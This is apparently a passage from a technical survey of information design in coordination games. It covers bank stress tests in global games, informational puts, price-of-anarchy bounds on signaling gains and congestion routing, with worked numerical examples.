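The tolerance is constant because every percentage point of probability on which the players coordinate is equally valuable to the designer, whatever the state. States differ in how far they fall short of risk dominance, which is measured by 2ℓ − *r*. States where this shortfall is negative create slack, which the designer uses to include other states, starting with those that have the smallest shortfall. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics that uses the same kind of ranking to find the most powerful test for a given rate of false alarms.

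Ebert and colleagues give an example with three states.

| State | Probability | *r* | ℓ | Price 2ℓ − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

State 2 provides a budget of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Including all of state 3 uses 0.3, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to include half of state 1, which has probability 0.25. The players therefore coordinate on the risky equilibrium with probability 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. Under full disclosure they would do so only in state 2, with probability 0.2, and with no information they would never do so.

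Risk dominance gives a usable answer in this game, while the other two rules give extreme ones. Under the best-equilibrium rule, the players always take the risky action, because *r* is at least ℓ in every state. Under the worst-equilibrium rule, no public signal helps the designer, because a player who takes the risky action alone gets 0, which is never more than ℓ.

The method also covers payoffs like those of the investment game. A firm loses θ by leaving joint investment and 1 − θ by leaving joint refusal. The second loss minus the first is 1 − 2θ, which is −3 in the good state and 3 in the bad one. At a prior of 1/4, the good state contributes −0.75 in expectation, enough to offset a probability of 0.25 in the bad state. The designer therefore recommends investing always in the good state and a third of the time in the bad one. Firms receive this recommendation half of the time, and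 it raises their belief in the good state to 1/2.

This designer wants investment for its own sake. Joint investment in the bad state loses each firm 1, so a designer who cared about the firms' payoffs would disclose the state. In the three-state example, a designer who cares about the players' payoffs puts state 1 ahead of state 3, reversing the earlier order. Coordinating in state 1 uses twice as much of the budget as in state 3, but it gains each player 3.5 instead of 1. The designer therefore uses the whole budget on state 1, and the probability of coordination falls to 0.6 while each player's expected payoff rises from 5.325 to 5.55.

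Risk dominance predicts which equilibrium people will play, but the other one is still an equilibrium. One argument for this prediction is that a small amount of private uncertainty can eliminate the riskier equilibrium.

### A bank and its investors

A *global game* is a coordination game in which each player has their own slightly inaccurate estimate of the state. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that, in games with two players and two actions, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains when the errors in these estimates are very small.

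Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a global game with a continuum of investors, none of whom can affect the outcome alone. A bank's strength is a number θ, called the *fundamentals*, and *A* is the fraction of investors who lend to it. The bank defaults if *A* ≤ 1 − θ, so it always fails when θ ≤ 0, always survives when θ > 1, and otherwise survives only if enough investors lend. Each investor privately receives an estimate of θ. The policymaker publicly commits to a test, the bank takes it, and all investors see the result before deciding whether to lend. The policymaker assumes that the investors will play the worst equilibrium.

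Suppose θ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, and estimates of it have errors uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. An investor who lends gains 0.4 if the bank survives and loses 0.6 if it defaults, so an investor lends if the chance of survival is above 60 percent.

Without a test, banks with θ at or below 0.6 default. Suppose investors lend only when their estimate is above some cut-off. An investor at the cut-off has no idea how their estimate ranks among the others, so they consider every value of *A* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If banks at or below some strength θ would default under this cut-off, that investor puts the chance of survival at θ, and lending is worthwhile only if θ is above 0.6. This investor is the many-player counterpart of a firm that gives the other firm even odds of investing.

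In standard global games, a more precise public signal brings multiple equilibria back, because investors start to rely on what they all know instead of their own estimates. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) finds that when players begin with different priors, a sufficiently precise public signal can instead leave a single threshold equilibrium. A policymaker therefore has to consider how a test will affect investors' reasoning about each other, as well as how much they will learn from it about the bank.

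### Acting alike without thinking alike

Inostroza and Pavan prove that the policymaker loses nothing by using tests after which all investors make the same choice. This is obvious under the best-equilibrium rule but surprising under the worst-equilibrium rule, because information that helps investors coordinate might also help them coordinate on refusing.

For any test, the designer can work out which banks would survive in the worst equilibrium after each result, and then also announce whether this bank is one of them. In the example with no test, the designer announces only whether θ is above 0.6.

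An investor who would have lent even if nobody else did will still lend after a favourable announcement. The announcement rules out only cases in which the bank would have defaulted and lending would have lost money. Bayes' rule leaves the relative odds of the remaining cases unchanged, so lending is at least as attractive as before.

The second group of investors would have lent without the announcement because they could count on the first group to lend. The first group still lends, and the announcement again removes only cases in which lending loses money, so the second group lends too. The same argument applies to every later group, so everyone who would have lent without the announcement also lends with it.

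But those investors alone are enough to save every bank that receives the favourable announcement. The investors who would have refused now know that the bank will survive, so they lend as well. If the announcement is unfavourable, everyone learns that θ is at most 1, and in the worst equilibrium they all refuse to lend.

For example, a bank with θ = 0.62 survives if more than 38 percent of investors lend to it. With no test, investors lend only if their estimate of θ is above 0.62, so half of them lend and the bank survives, while the other half miss a gain of 0.4. Once the policymaker announces that θ is above 0.6, all of them lend. The extra announcement does not change which banks survive, but it makes the investors better off.

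The investors still disagree about how strong the bank is. An investor with an estimate of 0.54 now knows that θ is between 0.6 and 0.64, while one with an estimate of 0.70 thinks it could be as high as 0.8. The test must preserve some of this disagreement. If the policymaker announced that θ is exactly 0.62, everyone would know that the bank needs 38 percent of investors, and it would again be an equilibrium for all of them to refuse.

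Without the exact figure, investors whose estimates are above 1.1 still know that the bank is safe whatever others do, so they lend. Investors with slightly lower estimates can count on some of them to lend, so they lend too, and so on down. When θ is 0.62, nobody has an estimate above 1.1, but this reasoning still holds because it depends on what investors think others might believe. Inostroza and Pavan conclude that a good stress test should make the market's response predictable without creating a consensus about the bank's soundness.

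### How low the pass mark can go

The policymaker can use a public signal to improve on what would have happened anyway. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, Goldstein and Huang (2016) study a policymaker who commits to abandon a regime, such as a currency peg, whenever its fundamentals are below a threshold. When people see that the policymaker has kept the regime, they become more optimistic about it and less likely to attack. The equivalent for a bank is a test with a single pass mark.

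In the numerical example, the lowest safe pass mark is just above 0.52. The hardest investor to convince has an estimate of 0.62 and thinks θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.52 to 0.72. If banks up to 0.6 default, this investor puts the chance of survival at 0.12/0.20, or exactly 60 percent. The investor learns nothing from a pass if the mark is 0.52 or lower. A slightly higher mark rules out some of the cases in which the bank defaults, which makes lending worthwhile and lets the chain continue down to the weakest passing bank.

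The investors' private estimates can either help or hurt the policymaker. If investors knew only the prior, every bank that needs their help would default without a test. The best pass mark would then be just above 1/3, because investors who have the same beliefs lend in the worst equilibrium only if the probability that θ exceeds 1 is above 60 percent.

| Investors' private knowledge | Banks that default with no test | Banks that default with the best pass mark |
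|---|---|---|
| None | θ up to 1 | θ up to about 0.33 |
| Own estimate, accurate to 0.1 | θ up to 0.6 | θ up to about 0.52 |

Investors' private estimates save banks when there is no test, because they start a chain of reasons to lend. But they also make investors harder to persuade with a test, since an investor who already knows that a bank is above the pass mark learns nothing from the pass. Under the best-equilibrium rule, the policymaker could pass every bank above 0 whether or not investors had private estimates.

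### When a pass needs more detail

Under the best-equilibrium rule, pass/fail recommendations are enough, whatever the investors privately know. Inostroza and Pavan prove that under the worst-equilibrium rule, a pass/fail test is enough if private estimates have the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, meaning that a higher estimate is always stronger evidence for a better bank over a worse one, as with normally distributed errors. Public news then cannot change which investors are more optimistic.

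The property matters because it ensures that investors follow a cut-off in the worst equilibrium. Suppose a detailed test gives several kinds of pass, and everyone lends after each of them. Then, for every possible cut-off, an investor exactly at that cut-off must strictly gain from lending after each kind of pass they might hear. If the policymaker merges these passes into one result, the investor's expected gain is an average of positive numbers, so it is still positive and the extra detail is unnecessary.

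If public news can reverse which investors are more optimistic, different investors start the chain after different results, and merging the results can break it. In Inostroza and Pavan's example, θ is again uniform between −1 and 2, each investor receives either a high or a low private signal, and investors lend only if they believe the chance of survival is above 52 percent. If the test passes every bank above 0, both kinds of investor think θ is above 1 with probability 1/2, so refusal by all is an equilibrium.

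Now suppose the test also reports whether a passing bank is middling (θ between 5/6 and 7/6) or extreme (any other θ above 0). After an "extreme" report, investors with the high signal think θ exceeds 1 with probability 8/15, or about 53 percent, so they lend whatever the others do. Their lending saves every extreme bank with θ above 1/3. Investors with the low signal therefore put the chance of survival at 11/15 or more, and they lend too.

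After a "middling" report, investors with the low signal are instead the more optimistic ones, with a probability of 2/3 that θ is at least 1. They lend first, and this convinces the others.

All banks above 0 survive under this test, which no pass/fail test can achieve here. As in the investment game, merging messages that lead to the same action would bring back an equilibrium in which everyone refuses.

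### Passing a weaker bank and failing a stronger one

Even when pass/fail results are enough, a single pass mark may not save the most banks. In the numerical example, the following test does better than any single mark.

| Fundamentals θ | Result |
|---|---|
| up to 0.46 | fail |
| 0.46 to 0.50 | pass |
| 0.50 to 0.53 | fail |
| above 0.53 | pass |

With a single mark, banks up to about 0.52 fail. Under this test, banks in the small band from 0.52 to 0.53 also fail, but those in the wider band from 0.46 to 0.50 survive.

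The investor with an estimate of 0.62 knows that θ is at least 0.52, so this investor does not care what the test does with banks between 0.46 and 0.50. But failing the banks between 0.52 and 0.53 raises the investor's estimate of the bank's chance of survival from 60 percent to 0.12/0.19, or about 63 percent.

The gap in the middle matters to investors with lower estimates. An investor with an estimate of 0.50 who hears "pass" knows that the bank is either between 0.46 and 0.50 or between 0.53 and 0.60. The second range is wider, so even if every bank up to 0.50 defaulted, the chance of survival would be 7/11, about 64 percent. The weaker banks survive because investors cannot tell them from stronger ones.

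Inostroza and Pavan identify when a single pass mark is optimal despite this possibility. Besides the monotone likelihood ratio property, they require that the investors who are hardest to convince cannot rule out that the bank is beyond saving. This condition fails in the example because an investor with an estimate of 0.62 can rule that out. The policymaker must also value the survival of stronger banks sufficiently more than that of weaker ones.

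Inostroza and Pavan show that in Goldstein and Huang's setting, a single pass mark can be suboptimal if the policymaker only wants to minimise the probability of default. This can happen even when investors' errors are normally distributed and investors cannot rule out any level of bank strength. If investors' estimates are very accurate, the best test that does not randomise alternates between passes and fails in many thin bands. Above the strength at which banks would survive with no test, it passes nearly every bank.

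A regulator would have trouble defending such a test to a bank that failed while a weaker competitor passed. The policymaker also needs to know how accurate the investors' estimates are. If their errors were at most 0.08 instead of 0.1, the hardest investors to convince would already know that θ is above 0.53. They would learn nothing from the four-band test, and in the worst equilibrium every passing bank with θ up to 0.6 would default. A single mark at 0.52 would fail in the same way, but a more cautious one at 0.55 would still work.

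### News that arrives only when players stop cooperating

The designer can also watch how people behave before deciding whether to say more. *Informational Puts* studies a large population of players who share the same beliefs and observe how many of them are currently cooperating. Each player can change action only at random times, for example because loans come up for renewal on different dates.

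The designer says nothing as long as the players cooperate. If cooperation falls too far below a target, the designer releases a public signal that is very likely to make everyone slightly more optimistic but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. If cooperation keeps falling, the designer sends another such signal. This policy is called an informational put, after the put options that protect an investor against a fall in prices.

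To see how this works, extend the investment game to many firms. At each moment, a firm that invests earns θ − 1 + *A*, where *A* is now the fraction of firms investing, and a firm that stays out earns 0. Suppose the firms are patient. A firm deciding today then cares about the average of *A* until its next chance to change. That average is *A*/2 if all other firms leave as soon as they can, and (1 + *A*)/2 if they all join as soon as they can. Investing is therefore worthwhile whatever the others do when

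$$m>\tfrac23-\tfrac{A}{6},$$

and a mistake whatever they do when *m* is below 1/2 − *A*/6. If all firms currently invest, these limits are 1/2 and 1/3. At any belief between them, continued investment and a general exit could both be equilibria.

Suppose all firms invest and the belief is 0.49. If a firm expects the others to leave and the designer to stay silent, investing is worth 3 × 0.49 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.03, so the firm leaves too. Suppose instead that the designer will respond as soon as *A* falls to 0.99, with a signal that moves the belief either up to 0.505 or down to 0.4125. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises with a probability of about 84 percent. At 0.505, investing is worthwhile whatever the others do, so firms that left will return. A firm considering leaving therefore expects most others to be investing for most of the time until its next decision. Investing is then worth about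 0.38, even if every firm leaves when the belief falls, so no firm wants to leave first and the designer never has to send the signal.

At lower beliefs, one such signal is not enough. From 0.40, a signal that moves the belief either up to 0.505 or halfway down to the lower limit would bring good news only 24 percent of the time. But the designer can raise the belief in several steps. Signals like the one above secure investment at beliefs down to about 0.44. From slightly lower beliefs, the designer therefore only has to reach 0.44, which secures investment at beliefs down to about 0.41. From 0.40, reaching 0.41 is then enough. Repeating this reasoning extends the safe region to every belief above 1/3 when all firms currently invest.

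A harsher signal would also deter exit from 0.40 in a single step. If it moved the belief to either 0.505 or 0, the news would be good about 79 percent of the time. But if firms started to leave, the designer would not want to send it, because one time in five it would end investment for good. With the milder signals, the belief stays above the lower limit even after bad news, and the designer can still restore full investment. The threat to send them is therefore credible without any commitment to future signals.

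The main theorem in *Informational Puts* is that, even in the worst equilibrium, this policy gives the designer a value arbitrarily close to the highest possible in the best equilibrium of the dynamic game, which may be less favourable than that of a one-off game. With a prior of 1/4, cooperation needs an initial signal that lifts the belief above the lower limit. If all firms already invest, that limit is 1/3 and the signal succeeds almost 75 percent of the time, as in the one-off game under the best-equilibrium rule. The chance falls to 60 percent if half of them have left, because the limit is then about 0.42, and to 50 percent if none invest, because the limit is then 1/2. The designer should therefore send this first signal immediately.

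The theorem requires that players become more willing to cooperate as others do, and that some state make cooperation worthwhile even for a player who cooperates alone. There must also be some delay in changing actions, though it can be very short. If everyone could switch at once, a mass exit would be over before the designer could respond, and the bad equilibrium would survive.

Players must also expect each other to reason correctly even after others have behaved in a way the theory rules out, which is a stronger requirement than in a one-off game. With a finite number of players $N$, a gap remains, and the proven bound on it shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/9}$, so making the bound ten times smaller takes a billion times as many players.

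The designer's response to falling cooperation is essential. In earlier models of staggered choices, public beliefs change randomly instead, and players end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. Koh (2025) reports in *Research Statement* that adding informational puts to a general process of outside learning still selects the equilibrium with the most cooperation. Koh also describes a related model, *Inertial Coordination Games*, in which past actions affect later payoffs. Players settle on the risk-dominant action only if they learn slowly enough. If they learn quickly, a shock can start a self-fulfilling spiral, so a designer may not be able to rely on risk dominance in fast-moving markets.

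### Knowledge, timing and commitment

The three approaches suit different situations.

| | Risk-dominance pooling | Tests for privately informed investors | Informational puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium assumed | risk-dominant | worst | worst |
| Players' private knowledge | none | own estimates, of known accuracy | none in the main model |
| Timing | one signal, one choice | one test, one choice | staggered choices, news at any time |
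| Commitment | to the whole scheme | to the whole test | at most to the first signal |

The commitment behind a test is hard to keep. Under the four-band test, a regulator must fail a bank with fundamentals of 0.51, even though investors would have lent to it after a pass. If investors expected the regulator to relent in such cases, a pass would no longer rule out fundamentals between 0.50 and 0.53. The investor with an estimate of 0.62 would then have no reason to lend, and the passing banks up to 0.6 could all default. Goldstein and Huang's policymaker is similarly tempted to relent when a regime just below the threshold could still survive.

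Informational puts avoid most of this problem. If the initial belief is high enough, the designer may not need to commit to how each signal depends on the state, provided that players take the messages at face value. If the initial belief is lower, the designer still needs to make that commitment for the first signal.

The approach a regulator can use may depend on timing. When a bank's loans come due on different dates, the regulator has time to respond to the first withdrawals. If depositors can all withdraw on the same afternoon, the regulator has to publish enough information beforehand to make them stay.

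## How much the selection rule can change the measured gain from signaling

In *The Power of Signaling*, Nachbar and Xu (2020) measure how much a designer gains by moving from a narrow class of signaling schemes to a wider one, for example from full disclosure, which simply publishes the state, to all public schemes, or from public schemes to private ones. The designer wants to minimize social cost or maximize total payoff. When a scheme has several equilibria, they always evaluate it at the worst one.

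### A bound on the gain

Let $C(\varphi)$ be the expected social cost of scheme $\varphi$ in the equilibrium that the selection rule picks. If class $B$ includes every scheme in class $A$, the gain from using $B$ is the ratio

$$R(B:A)=\frac{\min_{\varphi\in A}C(\varphi)}{\min_{\varphi\in B}C(\varphi)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the wider class adds nothing, and a ratio of 2 means it halves the cost. For designers who maximise payoffs, the ratio is at most 1, and smaller values mean larger gains.

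Nachbar and Xu bound this ratio with the *price of anarchy*, which is the social cost of a game's worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost that any combination of actions could give. They apply it to the realised games, the ones that the players face once they know the state. Let $C_{\text{worst}}(\theta)$ be the worst equilibrium cost in state $\theta$, $\text{OPT}(\theta)$ the lowest possible cost, and $\text{PoA}$ the largest price of anarchy in any state. If class $A$ includes full disclosure, then for every scheme $\varphi'$ in $B$,

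$$\min_{\varphi\in A}C(\varphi)\ \le\ \sum_\theta p_0(\theta)\,C_{\text{worst}}(\theta)\ \le\ \text{PoA}\sum_\theta p_0(\theta)\,\text{OPT}(\theta)\ \le\ \text{PoA}\cdot C(\varphi').$$

The first sum is the cost of full disclosure, and the cost of the best scheme in $A$ is no higher. The next step applies the definition of the price of anarchy state by state. The last step holds because no scheme can push the cost below the optimum in any state. The gain is therefore at most the largest price of anarchy.

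The proof works only if the narrower class includes full disclosure. Compared with silence, the gain can be arbitrarily large. Nachbar and Xu give the example of a single player who must guess which of *n* equally likely actions gives a payoff of 1. The player expects 1/*n* under silence and gets 1 under full disclosure, although the price of anarchy is 1. Syrgkanis (2015), in *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information*, calls this kind of loss the information gap, meaning the welfare that would be lost to ignorance even if everyone worked for the common good.

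The designer must also care about the players' total cost or payoff. In the investment game, the firms have only one equilibrium once they know the state, which is the best outcome for them, so no scheme can serve them better than full disclosure. But for a designer who earns 1 for each firm that invests, the best public signal at a low prior is worth 1.5 times as much as full disclosure under the worst-equilibrium rule and 3 times as much under the best-equilibrium rule.

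### The same proof for an optimist

The selection rule affects only the cost of full disclosure in the proof, so under the best-equilibrium rule we can replace $C_{\text{worst}}(\theta)$ with the cost of the best equilibrium. The bound then becomes the largest *price of stability*, which is the cost of a game's best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost.

In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues justify the price of stability with the recommender argument, treating a network protocol as the recommender. They consider the price of anarchy better suited to situations where essentially no protocol mediates between the users.

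The two prices can differ greatly. In an example from Anshelevich and colleagues, *k* users share the cost of a link equally and can choose between a link that costs 1 and a link that costs *k*. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost *k* times the lowest possible. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that in games of this kind the best equilibrium costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times the optimum. With 100 users, the bound on the gain from signaling is 100 under worst-case selection and about 5.2 under best-case selection.

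The proof also implies that the pessimist's lowest expected cost is at most the price of anarchy times the optimist's. This is because full disclosure keeps the pessimist's expected cost to at most the price of anarchy times the expected optimum, and the optimist's expected cost can never be below that optimum.

### Values for congestion games

In a congestion game with affine costs, each resource costs a fixed amount plus a constant times the number of users. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2008) reports a price of anarchy of 5/2 for these games, even if players use mixed or correlated strategies. The price of stability is 1 + √3/3, or about 1.58. Replacing full disclosure with any other scheme therefore cuts the cost by at most 60 percent under the worst-equilibrium rule and at most about 37 percent under the best-equilibrium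 rule.

A game with three players and six resources is enough to reach the ratio of 5/2. The cost of using a resource equals its number of users. Each player owns one resource of type *a* and one of type *b*, and can use either this pair or the other two players' *a* resources plus the next player's *b* resource. If all three players use their own pairs, each has a cost of 2, which is the optimum and also an equilibrium. If all three use the alternative, each has a cost of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. This is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone to their own pair would share *a* with two others and *b* with one, and would still have a cost of 3 + 2 = 5.

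These figures are ceilings for a whole class of games, so the best-equilibrium rule can have a lower ceiling without producing a smaller gain in every game. For example, if mixed equilibria count, public signals in the three-road game improve on full disclosure only under the best-equilibrium rule.

Taxes on resources that improve the guarantee for the worst equilibrium can weaken the guarantee for the best one. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, study taxes that depend only on each resource's own cost function and do not count towards the social cost. With affine costs, the taxes that minimize the price of anarchy reduce it from 2.5 to about 2.012, but raise the price of stability from 1.58 to 2.012. Chandan and colleagues prove that such taxes make the two prices equal whenever costs are convex and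 nondecreasing.

### The robbers' game

Nachbar and Xu use a bank robbery to show that private signals can beat public ones. Two robbers, a lock-picker and a demolitions expert, are in a vault with a pile of cash and two safes, one of them empty. The full safe holds a gold bar and a fragile crystal. If the lock-picker opens it, the lock-picker keeps the bar and the demolitions expert collects the crystal on the way out. If the demolitions expert opens it, the explosion destroys the crystal and leaves only the bar. If both go to the same safe, they get in each other's way and leave with nothing. The heist leader knows which safe is full and wants the largest total haul.

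Let the cash be worth 0.5 to each robber who takes it, the bar 0.6 and the crystal 1. If both robbers know which safe is full, they face the following payoffs, with the lock-picker's payoff listed first.

| | Expert takes cash | Expert opens full safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock-picker takes cash** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| **Lock-picker opens full safe** | 0.6, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the best equilibrium, the lock-picker opens the safe and the expert takes cash, for a total of 1.6, the social optimum. In another, they swap roles and the total is 1.1. In a third, mixed equilibrium, the lock-picker takes cash with probability 10/11 and the expert with probability 5/6. The lock-picker expects 0.5 and the expert about 0.55, for a total of about 1.05. The probability that both take cash is about three quarters, because each fears meeting the other at the safe.

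Full public disclosure is therefore worth about 1.05 under the worst-equilibrium rule and 1.6 under the best-equilibrium rule. Nachbar and Xu prove that no public signal does better in the worst case. If the robbers are less than 5/6 sure which safe is full, both take cash, for a total of 1. If they are more sure than that but not certain, they have a mixed equilibrium worth less than 1.05.

Under Nachbar and Xu's private scheme, the lock-picker learns which safe is full and the expert learns nothing. The expert takes cash, the lock-picker opens the full safe, and the total haul is 1.6. Private signals therefore appear to raise the haul by about half under the worst-equilibrium rule, but they add nothing under the best-equilibrium rule, because public disclosure already yields 1.6.

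The argument for 1.6 has a gap, though. Nachbar and Xu describe cash as the expert's dominant choice under the private scheme, but their payoffs allow other equilibria. In one, the expert always goes to safe 1. When safe 2 is full, the lock-picker opens it and the expert still collects the crystal. When safe 1 is full, the lock-picker takes cash to avoid a collision, and the expert gets the bar. The expert's average payoff is 0.8, compared with 0.75 from taking cash, so neither robber wants to change. The total is only 1.35, and a mixed version of this equilibrium yields about 1.32. Nachbar and Xu treat private schemes as recommendations that players obey, a simplification that is valid only under the best-equilibrium rule.

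The leader can repair the scheme by leaving the lock-picker uninformed a quarter of the time, without telling the expert when. An uninformed lock-picker takes cash, because opening a safe at random pays at most 0.3. The expert then gains 0.2 on average by taking cash instead of trying a safe. When the lock-picker is informed, taking cash loses the expert at most 0.05 on average. Since 0.25 × 0.2 is more than 0.75 × 0.05, the only equilibrium is for the expert to take cash and an informed lock-picker to open the full safe.

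| What the leader reveals | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The full safe, to both | about 1.05 | 1.6 |
| The full safe, to the lock-picker | about 1.32 | 1.6 |
| The full safe, to the lock-picker three quarters of the time | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The leader can do better with a chain of reports like those in the investment game. If the expert also receives one of two private reports, which reveal something about what the lock-picker knows but nothing about the safes, the guaranteed total rises to about 1.55. Longer chains bring it arbitrarily close to 1.6. The ceiling for private signals in the worst case is therefore 1.6, and the comparison with public signals still holds.

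### When each driver is too small to matter

Signaling can also matter a great deal in games where selection does not. In *non-atomic* routing, traffic consists of a continuum of drivers, each too small to affect anyone's travel time. Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, explain why all equilibria then have the same cost. With $f_e$ the traffic on road $e$ and $c_e$ its travel time, every equilibrium minimises

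$$\sum_e\int_0^{f_e}c_e(x)\,dx.$$

If more traffic never makes a road faster, this function is convex, so each road has the same travel time in every equilibrium. The price of anarchy therefore equals the price of stability, and with affine costs both are at most 4/3. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2025) extend the conclusion to private signals in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*. In these congestion games, a designer can choose private recommendations so that every equilibrium gives the same expected total payoff as the intended one.

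The bound of 4/3 is still attainable. In a crowd version of the three-road game, one unit of traffic chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and two uncertain roads. One uncertain road is good and has a cost of *x* when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, and the other has a cost of 2. Under full disclosure, everyone takes the good road, and the cost is 1. Nachbar and Xu show that every other public signal also leads to a cost of 1, because drivers crowd onto the more promising road until it is no better than the fixed-cost road.

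Now suppose the designer tells a random half of the drivers which road is good. They take it, and each has a cost of 1/2. An uninformed driver who took an uncertain road would have an expected cost of at least 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, so the other half take the safe road, at a cost of 1 each. The average cost falls to 3/4, which is the optimum, and the ratio of 1 to 3/4 is exactly 4/3. Nachbar and Xu reach any ratio above 1 by using steeper cost functions for the good road. Equilibrium selection doesn't affect the results in these examples, so they show that the optimist's bound is also tight.

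Signaling seems to help much less on real road networks. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, computed the best public signals about traffic volume for networks from Sioux Falls, eastern Massachusetts and four parts of Berlin, using affine costs and 40 random trips per network. On average, travel costs with no signal were only 0.4 to 0.6 percent higher than with the best public signal, and full disclosure was optimal in almost every case. Costs under full disclosure were about 1 percent above the social optimum, so even private signals could not have improved on full disclosure by more than that.

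Selection becomes important again if drivers are slightly careless. Massicot and Langbort assume that drivers accept any route within some tolerance of the fastest, and their planner prepares for the worst outcome this allows. In one small network, every driver has a travel time of 1 in the exact equilibrium. If drivers tolerate a route half a unit slower than the best one, they may all take the same middle route and have a travel time of 2. In a chain of *N* such networks, the average delay can be at least *N* times the tolerance. Christodoulou and colleagues' results show a similar effect for affine costs. If drivers accept routes up to 10 percent slower than the best alternative, the price of anarchy rises from 1.33 to about 1.52 and the price of stability falls to about 1.25.

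### Sharing clues in a search

Comparisons between two specific equilibria can be just as sensitive to selection. Nakajima (2026), in *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?*, asks whether two searchers should share their clues. A prize is in one of two places. Each searcher looks in one, and they split the prize if both find it. Each clue is right with probability 3/5. With probability ρ, both clues come from the same source and are identical; otherwise they are independent.

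Sharing gives the searchers a better estimate of where the prize is, but may also send both to the same place. Nakajima compares two equilibria. In the one without sharing, the searchers treat their private clues symmetrically. In the one after sharing, both randomise in the same way given their common belief. In this comparison, sharing raises the chance of finding the prize exactly when ρ is between about 0.536 and 1.

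But without sharing there is also an equilibrium in which the two searchers always look in different places, so they always find the prize. A searcher whose clue points to the other place still expects 0.4 by staying, but only 0.6/2 = 0.3 by joining the other searcher. Sharing cannot improve on this equilibrium and can eliminate it. If the clues are independent and agree, both searchers are about 69 percent sure of the same place, and both go there. The table compares the chances of finding the prize.

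| Chance of a common source | Nakajima's equilibrium, private clues | Nakajima's equilibrium, shared clues | Best equilibrium, private clues | Best equilibrium, shared clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 7/12 | 0.70 | 0.7125 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.711 | 0.716 | 1 | 1 |

When ρ is between 0.536 and 1, sharing clues raises the worst-case chance of finding the prize. After sharing, the searchers either split up, which always finds the prize, or randomise as in Nakajima's equilibrium, which is therefore the worst case. Without sharing, the worst equilibrium is no better than Nakajima's private one. At the values of ρ in the table, the gain this guarantees is about one percentage point or less.

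## What can be computed under each rule

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand, but a navigation app with thousands of users needs an algorithm to choose its signals. The selection rule affects which algorithms work. An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the game. An efficient algorithm for an *NP-hard* problem would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

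### Models that need no selection rule

Early algorithmic studies of public signals mostly avoided games in which the selection rule matters. As Zhou and colleagues explain, some used zero-sum games or non-atomic routing, where all equilibria at a given belief have the same value. Others assumed that the receivers do not affect each other, so each faces a separate decision problem.

Some recent work still assumes best-case selection. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) studies organisations in which managers can see the messages sent to their subordinates. In one example, a supplier wants at least two of three managers to buy a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The first manager buys if the probability that it is good is at least 1/2, and the other two require 2/3. With fully private messages, the supplier always succeeds. If the first manager also sees the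 messages to the other two, the chance of success falls to 5/6. If the managers form a chain of command, it falls to 3/4. Each manager cares only about the product, so the selection rule matters only for ties, which Zabarnyi settles in the supplier's favour.

Routing is a more interesting case, because drivers do affect each other. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2022), in *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games*, study a continuum of drivers on roads whose costs have the form

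$$c_e^\theta(x)=a_e x+b_e^\theta.$$

The state, such as the weather or an accident, changes only the fixed part of a road's cost. The equilibrium cost is unique at each belief, so a single function $C(p)$ replaces $C_{\text{best}}$ and $C_{\text{worst}}$.

If all drivers have the same origin and destination, this function consists of linear pieces. It is also concave if the network is *series-parallel*, meaning that one can build it from single roads by joining networks end to end or side by side. When the cost is concave, splitting the prior never raises the average cost, so full disclosure is optimal. For any network that is not series-parallel, Griesbach and colleagues construct costs for which full disclosure is not optimal.

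Their example has two routes, each made up of one road that costs *x* when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it and one road that always costs 1. The two roads come in opposite orders, so a connecting road lets drivers use both congestible roads and avoid the fixed-cost ones. The connecting road costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. If drivers know that it is free, they all take it, and each has a total cost of 2. If they know that it costs 1, they split evenly between the two routes, and each has a total cost of 1.5. Full disclosure therefore leads to an average cost of 1.75. If drivers know nothing, the connecting road has an expected cost of 0.5, which is just high enough that they gain nothing by using it, and each has a total cost of only 1.5.

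If we know which roads drivers use after each signal, the equilibrium conditions are linear, and a linear program finds the best signaling scheme. The difficulty is finding the right sets of roads. Some networks have exponentially many candidate sets even with two states, though a test on a simplified road network of Sioux Falls found only a low two-digit number. For parallel roads, Griesbach and colleagues can list all candidate sets efficiently if the numbers of states and of driver populations are fixed.

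Optimal signaling can therefore be hard even when equilibrium selection doesn't matter. For general networks with these costs, Umang Bhaskar and co-authors proved in 2016 that it is NP-hard to guarantee a cost within any factor below 4/3 of the best public scheme's. Full disclosure guarantees a factor of 4/3 because the price of anarchy is at most 4/3.

### Choosing one resource each

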